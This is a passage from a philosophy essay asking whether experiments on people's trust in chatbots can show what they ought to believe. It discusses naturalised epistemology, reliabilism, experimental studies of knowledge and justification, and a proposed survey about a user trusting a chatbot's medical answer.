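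Some philosophers would reject the starting point. Jennifer Lackey requires a speaker's statement to be reliable but does not require the speaker to know that it is true. If reliability is the test, the lack of a sincere speaker matters less, but whether the user's belief is justified still depends on the chatbot's accuracy.

It is also unclear how often people believe chatbots by default. People seldom check citations, and many in the video experiment answered without watching the relevant part, but people who don't check an answer may still have evidence for it. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year, or has heard from friends that it is usually right, may be relying on its record, as Sosa allows for instruments. The people in the population task may have followed "ChatGPT" because of its reputation. That would meet Sosa's second condition but not the first, because the advice was no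 more accurate than their own answers.

A better test would present people with an unfamiliar person, chatbot and measuring device, without saying how accurate each one is, and compare how readily people believed them. If people believed the chatbot about as readily as the person, and the device much less, they would be giving the chatbot the trust they give a speaker by default. Researchers could then tell some participants that nobody would be held accountable for the source's mistakes. If this made people more cautious about the person but not about the chatbot, their trust in the chatbot would not depend on the accountability that is supposed to justify it.

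## Can evidence about trust show what people ought to believe?

Evidence about trust can show what people ought to believe only when combined with a premise about what makes a belief justified, and experiments can't fully supply that premise. Philosophers have still found several ways to argue from facts about belief to norms for belief. The arguments that use data on accuracy are stronger than those that use data on what people do or say.

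### Trusting a source and being right to trust it

A survey can show how many people trust a chatbot's medical answers, but not whether they should. Even if every adult in a country trusted the answers, that trust could be misplaced, since whole populations have trusted astrologers, and universal distrust could be misplaced too.

Trust is an especially poor guide to what people ought to believe because things unrelated to accuracy can produce it. *Earned, Not Manufactured* (Gulati, 2026) points out that regulators tend to define trust by standards such as transparency and accountability, but a chatbot's human-like manner can lead people to trust it whether or not it meets those standards.

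More facts don't remove the difficulty. Suppose researchers also found that the chatbot was right 95% of the time and that Marta knew this. To conclude that she ought to believe its answer, they would need a further claim, such as "people ought to believe sources that they know to be right 95% of the time". However obvious it seems, that claim is a norm, and no survey or experiment could have discovered it. Philosophers call this the is–ought gap: premises that only describe how things are do not entail a conclusion about how they ought to be.

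The objection applies to nearly every finding about AI advice. When researchers say that people give an algorithm too little weight, they assume that people should want accurate estimates. Few would dispute that assumption, but the data on people's estimates do not establish it.

### Quine's proposal and Kim's reply

Quine (1969), in *Epistemology Naturalized*, proposed that epistemologists "settle for psychology" and study how people form beliefs instead of trying to justify them. Earlier philosophers had hoped to derive science from sensory experience with certainty. Quine thought this was hopeless, since even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed.

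In Quine's version, epistemology becomes a branch of psychology. It studies how a person gets from patterns of light to a description of a three-dimensional world. On this view, experiments on AI advice are already epistemology, because researchers are looking for the laws that connect a chatbot's text to the beliefs it produces.

In *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology?"*, Kim (1988) agreed that nobody can derive science from experience with certainty. But he pointed out that this defeats only one theory of justification, and that others require less than certainty. His main objection was that Quine had changed the subject from epistemology, the study of whether evidence supports a belief, to psychology, the study of what causes it.

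Marta might believe the chatbot because of its good record or because of its friendly tone. Psychologists can describe how each produces belief, and the laws they find might look much the same. Only the record is a good reason to believe the answer, and a theory that mentions only causes cannot include this fact. Kim adds that the causal patterns probably differ between species, because each processes information in its own way, whereas how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis does not depend on who is considering it.

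Kim argues that if epistemologists drop justification, they also lose knowledge, because the usual concept of knowledge includes justification. He also doubts that psychologists can study beliefs without using norms. Suppose a participant moves a slider to show that she thinks a clot is 80% likely. If she has just said that she definitely has no clot, the researcher will suspect that she misread the scale. To treat the slider as a report of her belief, the researcher has to assume that her answers broadly make sense together, which is a minimal standard of rationality.

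### Measured accuracy as a premise

Kim accepts that facts are relevant to norms. If a car is good, something about it must make it good, such as its performance, comfort or economy. In the same way, if a belief is justified, some fact about it must make it so. Two beliefs that were alike in every factual respect could not differ in whether they were justified. Philosophers call this relation supervenience.

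If Kim is right, there are true principles that lead from facts to justification, and a theory of justification should state them. Reliabilism states one that experiments can readily use:

1. A belief is justified if the process that formed it yields true beliefs often enough.
2. The process that formed this belief yields true beliefs 83% of the time.
3. 83% is often enough.

**Conclusion:** this belief is justified.

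Experiments can measure how reliably people answer questions with an AI's help. For example, physicians with an AI assistant correctly answered roughly 83% of exam-style questions about skin disease. The relevant figure is for the person and the AI together, as explained in the discussion of computational reliabilism. But no experiment shows that reliability is what justifies a belief, or that the threshold for justification is 80% rather than 90%.

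An internalist can make a similar argument from data on what users know about a system's record. If participants were told how accurate the AI is and went on accepting the same answers, an internalist's verdict on their beliefs could therefore change, but a reliabilist's would not.

This kind of argument is sometimes more secure when it shows that a belief is not justified. Lay people who used older chatbots to identify a medical condition succeeded one-third of the time. If that is the relevant rate, it falls below every reliabilist threshold, so the argument doesn't depend on which threshold is correct.

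### Norms that ask for too much

Data can also count against a proposed norm by showing that people cannot follow it:

1. If people ought to do something, they can do it.
2. People cannot check every AI answer for themselves.

**Conclusion:** it is not the case that people ought to check every AI answer for themselves.

The first premise is that "ought" implies "can". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology*, this principle is some philosophers' main reason for bringing psychology into epistemology. Richard Grandy, for example, argues that we should not fault people for failing to follow strategies that are cognitively impossible for them.

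The argument works well when people really cannot do something. No doctor can follow every step by which a large neural network reaches a diagnosis, so it can't be true that she ought to. Similarly, the radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI could not work out exactly how far to revise their estimates.

Most of the evidence about checking, however, shows that people don't check, not that they can't. The participants who trusted a misleading chatbot about short videos could have watched the videos in a few minutes. People who solved puzzles with a chatbot followed fewer of its wrong answers when they received payment and feedback, so some must have been able to do better than they usually did. Checking 20 chatbot answers a day at three minutes each would take an hour, which is possible, but few people would think it worthwhile.

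One could replace the first premise with a weaker principle, that norms should not require more effort than the stakes justify. This is plausible and would excuse most people from checking what a chatbot says about a film. But applying it requires a judgement about how much effort is reasonable, and experiments can measure only how much effort checking takes.

The conclusion also does not count against the stricter-sounding rule "do not believe answers that you have not checked". Marta cannot check every answer, but she may be able to follow this rule by leaving the question open. People can do this. In the experiments on film details, those without AI declined to answer as many as 44% of the questions. The better objection to the rule is that anyone who applied it consistently would lose true beliefs, because she would have to give up most of what she has learned from doctors, maps and newspapers.

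Finally, showing that a person could not have done better may excuse her belief without justifying it. If Marta's only source of medical information is a chatbot that is usually wrong, nobody can blame her for using it, but most of the beliefs she gets from it will still be false. The principle matters more to those who think justified belief is responsible belief than to reliabilists.

### Choosing the method with the better record

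Some research compares ways of forming beliefs and finds that one yields more truths than another. This suggests a more direct argument:

1. Among the methods open to them, people ought to use the one that leads to the truest beliefs.
2. Studies show that a certain method leads to truer beliefs than the alternatives.

**Conclusion:** people ought to use that method.

Bishop and Trout (2005), in *The Pathologies of Standard Analytic Epistemology*, make the best-known case for an epistemology of this kind. They start from what they call Ameliorative Psychology, meaning research in psychology, statistics and AI that aims to help people reason better. Their main example is a rule that Lewis Goldberg published in 1965 for deciding whether a psychiatric patient was neurotic or psychotic, the two categories then in use. It takes five of the patient's scores on the MMPI, a standard personality questionnaire:

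x = (L + Pa + Sc) − (Hy + Pt)

The rule classifies a patient as neurotic if x is below 45 and psychotic otherwise. Goldberg compared it with 29 judges (13 experienced psychologists and 16 doctoral students) on 861 patients. The rule classified 70% of them correctly, while the best judge classified 67% correctly and the worst 55%. The experienced psychologists did no better than the students.

Bishop and Trout conclude that psychologists ought to use the rule for an initial diagnosis. They write that anyone who still preferred their own judgement four decades later would be either irresponsible or deeply ignorant. They reach similar conclusions about credit scoring, where formulas have largely replaced loan officers' judgement, and about presenting medical statistics as frequencies. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people have a disease, and 8 of those 10 test positive, along with 99 of the other 990.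 It is fairly easy to see that only 8 of the 107 people who test positive are ill, but most people find this hard to work out from percentages.

Bishop and Trout judge a method by how reliable it is and how easy it is to use. By that standard, people should often defer to AI. Most people in the age-guessing experiment, for example, would have done better by copying the AI. If people cannot tell when such a system is wrong and have no better method, they ought to copy its answers.

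Philosophers who reject naturalised epistemology say that such research cannot replace the evaluative questions. Bishop and Trout quote several of them:

- Michael Williams argues that to say someone knows something is to pass judgement on her claim, which a purely descriptive science does not do.
- Richard Feldman doubts that facts about how people reason can stand in for questions about how they should.
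- Laurence BonJour argues that a naturalised epistemology has no grounds for criticising beliefs such as astrology.

BonJour's complaint has less force against Bishop and Trout than against Quine's original proposal, because these two can criticise astrology by comparing its predictions with those of other methods. But that criticism assumes that true predictions are better than false ones, and Williams and Feldman can fairly ask where that standard comes from.

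One answer is that the "ought" comes from people's own aims. *Naturalism and Rationality* describes the possibility that all the important norms in epistemology are about the best means to an end, in which case empirical information can settle them. Quine came to hold a view like this. In 1986 he called normative epistemology "the technology of truth-seeking" and compared it to engineering. An engineer who knows that a client wants a bridge to carry trucks can tell her which steel to use without a theory of why anyone ought to want a bridge. Similarly, if Marta wants to know what is wrong with her leg, researchers can tell her which source is most likely to be right.

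This answer works for most practical purposes, but it has two limits. Someone who consults a chatbot for reassurance may not have the aim the advice assumes. More importantly, people who care about truth want both to believe truths and to avoid believing falsehoods, and these aims can conflict. Suppose again that the chatbot is right about 95% of routine questions and 60% of hard ones, and that 70 of Marta's 100 questions are hard.

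| What Marta believes | True beliefs | False beliefs | Score if a false belief costs 1 point | Score if it costs 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 70.5 | 29.5 | 41 | 11.5 |
| Only answers to routine questions | 28.5 | 1.5 | 27 | 25.5 |

Each true belief earns one point. She does better to believe everything if each false belief subtracts less than 1.5 points, and to believe only the routine answers if it subtracts more. Experiments can supply the numbers of true and false beliefs, but they cannot determine how bad an error is compared with a missed truth.

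The argument also supports advice about which methods to use better than it supports judgments about what to believe. Goldberg's rule misdiagnosed three in ten patients, so a psychologist could reasonably use it to choose an initial diagnosis without firmly believing the result. The study also doesn't show that psychologists were unreasonable before it was published.

Bishop and Trout acknowledge two further objections but leave them for their book. One is that their approach leads to scepticism. The other is that it is circular, because it uses science to decide which ways of reasoning are good, although science itself depends on reasoning. AI research has a practical version of the circularity problem. The researchers who studied chest X-rays measured accuracy against the average opinion of five specialists, so they had to assume that specialists' judgement was a good guide before they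 could assess anyone else's. This seems acceptable when the standard is clearly better than what it tests, but less so as AI systems overtake the experts.

The philosopher Mark Kaplan raises a related problem for naturalists in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that naturalists defend their position with arguments, which readers can hardly assess without the kind of intuitions about good reasoning that naturalists disparage.

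### Ordinary judgements as evidence

Most epistemologists do rely on such intuitions. They describe a case, such as Norman the clairvoyant, and reject a theory if it gives what seems to be the wrong verdict. If a theory of justification is supposed to capture a concept that people already use, surveys of ordinary judgements should be relevant:

1. A theory of justification should fit the concept that people use when they assess beliefs.
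2. People consistently judge that beliefs of a certain kind are justified, or that they are not.

**Conclusion:** a theory that says otherwise is probably mistaken.

Bishop and Trout reject the first premise. They note that philosophers usually expect a theory of justification to leave most existing judgements about knowledge unchanged, a presumption that Kim states openly. They argue that physicists would never have accepted relativity if they had rejected every theory that conflicted with people's considered judgements about time. They also point out that many people think an upward force acts on a tossed coin as it rises, although gravity is the only force acting on it apart from air resistance. Someone could describe perfectly what people mean by this force without learning anything about how coins move.

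This is also how they answer the objection that psychology cannot produce norms. In their view, conventional epistemology also starts with a description, of how philosophers judge cases, and has just as much trouble deriving a norm from it. They think psychology is in a better position because some of its recommendations have already improved people's decisions.

The comparison with physics is only partly fair. A coin moves the same way whatever people think about it, but what counts as a justified belief may depend partly on the standards that people share. The question is then whether people share any. Bishop and Trout cite a 2001 study in which Weinberg, Nichols and Stich described a man named Bob to participants. Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has long driven a Buick. He doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick and that Jill has replaced it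 with a Pontiac, which is also American. A large majority of Western participants said that Bob only believes that Jill drives an American car, but most East Asian and Indian participants said that he really knows it.

Later research casts doubt on this difference. As Nolte, Rose and Turri report in *Experimental Evidence that Knowledge Entails Justification*, a team led by Edouard Machery asked people in the US, India, Japan and Brazil whether a person in a similar story really knew something or "only thought she knew". Most denied that she knew, and the team later extended the finding to 23 countries. How researchers word the options therefore seems to matter at least as much as where participants live.

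### Does knowledge require justification?

Nolte and colleagues wanted to know whether people think knowledge requires justification, as most philosophers do. An earlier experiment suggested that they do not. Its participants read about Sunil, a delusional man who believed that Hillary Clinton was the US secretary of state because "demons" had told him. She held the post at the time. On a seven-point scale, participants on average leaned towards saying that Sunil knew she was secretary of state (4.85). But the earlier researchers had not asked whether his belief was justified, so participants might have thought it was.

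In their first two experiments, each with 261 US adults, Nolte and colleagues asked about both knowledge and justification. Each participant read one of five stories. In one, the police have strong evidence that Andy's daughter committed a serious crime. Andy considers the evidence but feels that she must be innocent, and he is right. Participants who read this story rated from 1 to 6 how much they agreed that Andy knew she was innocent and that his belief was justified. The two experiments differed only in how they asked about justification.

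| Statement about justification | Story | Agreement that the belief is justified | Agreement that the person knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Andy is justified in believing" | All five | 3.99 | 3.73 |
| | Andy | 4.77 | 4.08 |
| "The evidence justifies Andy in believing" | All five | 3.33 | 3.80 |
| | Andy | 2.77 | 4.60 |

With the first wording, people agreed more that the beliefs were justified than that they were knowledge, which fits the philosophers' view. With the second, they agreed more that the beliefs were knowledge. In Andy's story and one other, about half the participants said that the person had knowledge but that the evidence did not justify the belief.

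Nolte and colleagues suspected that participants were describing the situation from Andy's point of view. In a third experiment, they asked 105 people whether Andy "actually does know" or "only thinks he knows" that his daughter is innocent. Only 25% said he knows. A fourth experiment, with 275 people, offered similar options for both the justification and knowledge questions in all five stories. Across the stories, participants answered that the belief was actually justified 47% of the time and that the person actually knew 32% of the time.

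Nolte and colleagues conclude that, overall, people treat justification as necessary for knowledge, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. The fourth experiment again used the broader wording, "is justified", so none of the experiments tested whether people require justification by evidence once they stop taking Andy's point of view. And even if more people call a belief justified than call it knowledge, some may call it knowledge while denying that it is justified. The researchers add that their results do not show whether people are internalists, which is what matters most for beliefs about AI.

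### Confidence, truth and justification in everyday cases

In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues tested the traditional view that knowledge is justified true belief, using more ordinary cases than most earlier researchers had. They recruited a sample of 1,295 US adults, matched to the population by age, gender and political affiliation. Each participant read 16 short descriptions of a man named Steve. Some concerned a fictional astrophysical phenomenon called Galactic Pulse, and others concerned whether nitrous oxide emissions speed up climate change. After each description, participants said whether Steve knew the claim in question.

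The researchers independently varied whether the claim was true, whether Steve was confident or uncertain, and whether he was open-minded. They also varied whether his justification was strong or weak and whether it came from scientists, members of the participant's own political party or members of the opposing party.

Steve's confidence mattered most. People were 42 percentage points less likely to say he knew something when he was uncertain, and 18 points more likely when the claim was true. His type of justification made little difference, at most about 9 points for Galactic Pulse and 6 for climate change, and his open-mindedness had no measurable effect. The next table gives estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

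| Steve's attitude | The claim | His justification | Probability that people say he knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | True | Weak | 72–74% (Galactic Pulse) |
| Confident | False | Any | about 47–50% |
| Uncertain | True | Strong, from scientists | 31% |

Fischer and colleagues conclude that people's concept of knowledge is closer to strong belief, which need not be true. If ordinary judgements set the standard, someone who confidently believed a chatbot's false answer would count as knowing it about half the time. Hardly any epistemologist would accept this, which is a good reason not to treat the majority's judgement as decisive.

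But the experiment may not measure people's concept of knowledge accurately. It asked only whether Steve knew the claim. In the studies that Nolte and colleagues describe, people asked in this way often say that someone knows something false, but they stop doing so when they can answer that he "only thinks he knows" it. Some of Fischer and colleagues' participants may likewise have been reporting how things seemed to Steve.

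The traditional account of knowledge also makes the large effect of confidence less surprising, because it requires belief, and a man who is uncertain about a claim may not believe it. Justification may have mattered little partly because Steve had some grounds for the claim in every version. People might still have refused to say he knew if he had guessed.

### What people mean by "justified"

Mortini (2025), in *Epistemic justification and the folk conceptual gap*, argues that researchers who run surveys like that of Nolte and colleagues can't assume participants use "justified" as philosophers do, because it is a technical term when philosophers apply it to beliefs. In one large collection of online texts, 91% of uses of "justified belief" came from philosophical contexts. Outside philosophy, people mostly describe actions and emotions as justified. When participants said that Andy was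 justified, they may have meant that a father is morally entitled to stand by his daughter.

This fits the results well. Agreement that Andy's belief was justified averaged 4.77 when the question did not specify the kind of justification and 2.77 when it mentioned evidence.

Mortini accepts that the problem is less serious in other cases. Some researchers have asked people whether Harry is justified in believing that his lottery ticket has lost. In one version, he saw the winning numbers on the news. In the other, he knows only that his chance of winning was one in 14 million. People tend to call his belief justified in both versions, and their answers change with the size of the lottery, so they do seem to be thinking about evidence.

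The lottery result also has some bearing on AI. Several philosophers deny that odds alone can justify Harry in believing that his ticket has lost. If they are right, an accuracy rate alone might not justify Marta in believing a particular answer. Most lay people seem to disagree with these philosophers, at least when the odds are overwhelming, but a chatbot that is right 95% of the time offers far worse odds than Harry's.

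Experts do not agree on what knowledge is either. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, rated several definitions. About half of the philosophers (49%) rejected the idea that knowledge is just true belief, while 52% of the computer scientists accepted it. Only 47% of the philosophers accepted that knowledge is justified true belief, and 34% rejected it.

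They also disagreed about whether language models know anything; 11% of the philosophers and 34% of the computer scientists thought they did. Whether models know anything doesn't settle whether a user is justified in believing their answers, since people can learn the temperature from a thermometer, which knows nothing.

### An experiment on beliefs that come from AI

None of these experiments asked people to judge a belief that someone had taken from an AI system. A suitable experiment would tell participants that Marta asked a chatbot about her leg and believed its answer. It would randomly vary how often the chatbot is right about such questions and what reasons Marta has to believe the answer. Simple reliabilism and internalism would imply different verdicts on whether her belief is justified in two of the four versions.

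| How often the chatbot is right | What Marta has to go on | Simple reliabilism | Internalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Her doctor recommended it and it has answered her well for a year | Justified | Justified |
| 95% | Nothing | Justified | Not justified |
| 40% | Her doctor recommended it and it has answered her well for a year | Not justified | Justified |
| 40% | Nothing | Not justified | Not justified |

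The story should not reveal whether Marta has a clot, since people might judge her belief by how things turned out. Other participants could read about a stranger or a measuring device instead, which would test whether people think default trust is reasonable only towards human speakers. The researchers would need about 390 participants per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between, say, 50% and 60% of people calling a belief justified.

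The wording would be the hardest part. Mortini suggests replacing "justified" with questions such as whether a belief is reasonable "given the available evidence". This is clearer, but it would favour internalism here, because a good record that Marta has never heard of is not evidence available to her. Telling participants that a justified belief is one from a reliable source would favour reliabilism just as strongly. Mortini accepts that no wording is entirely neutral and recommends using several. If people judged Marta's belief favourably under one wording and not under another, the researchers would learn that people assess beliefs in more than one way, but they would still have to argue about which way amounts to justification.
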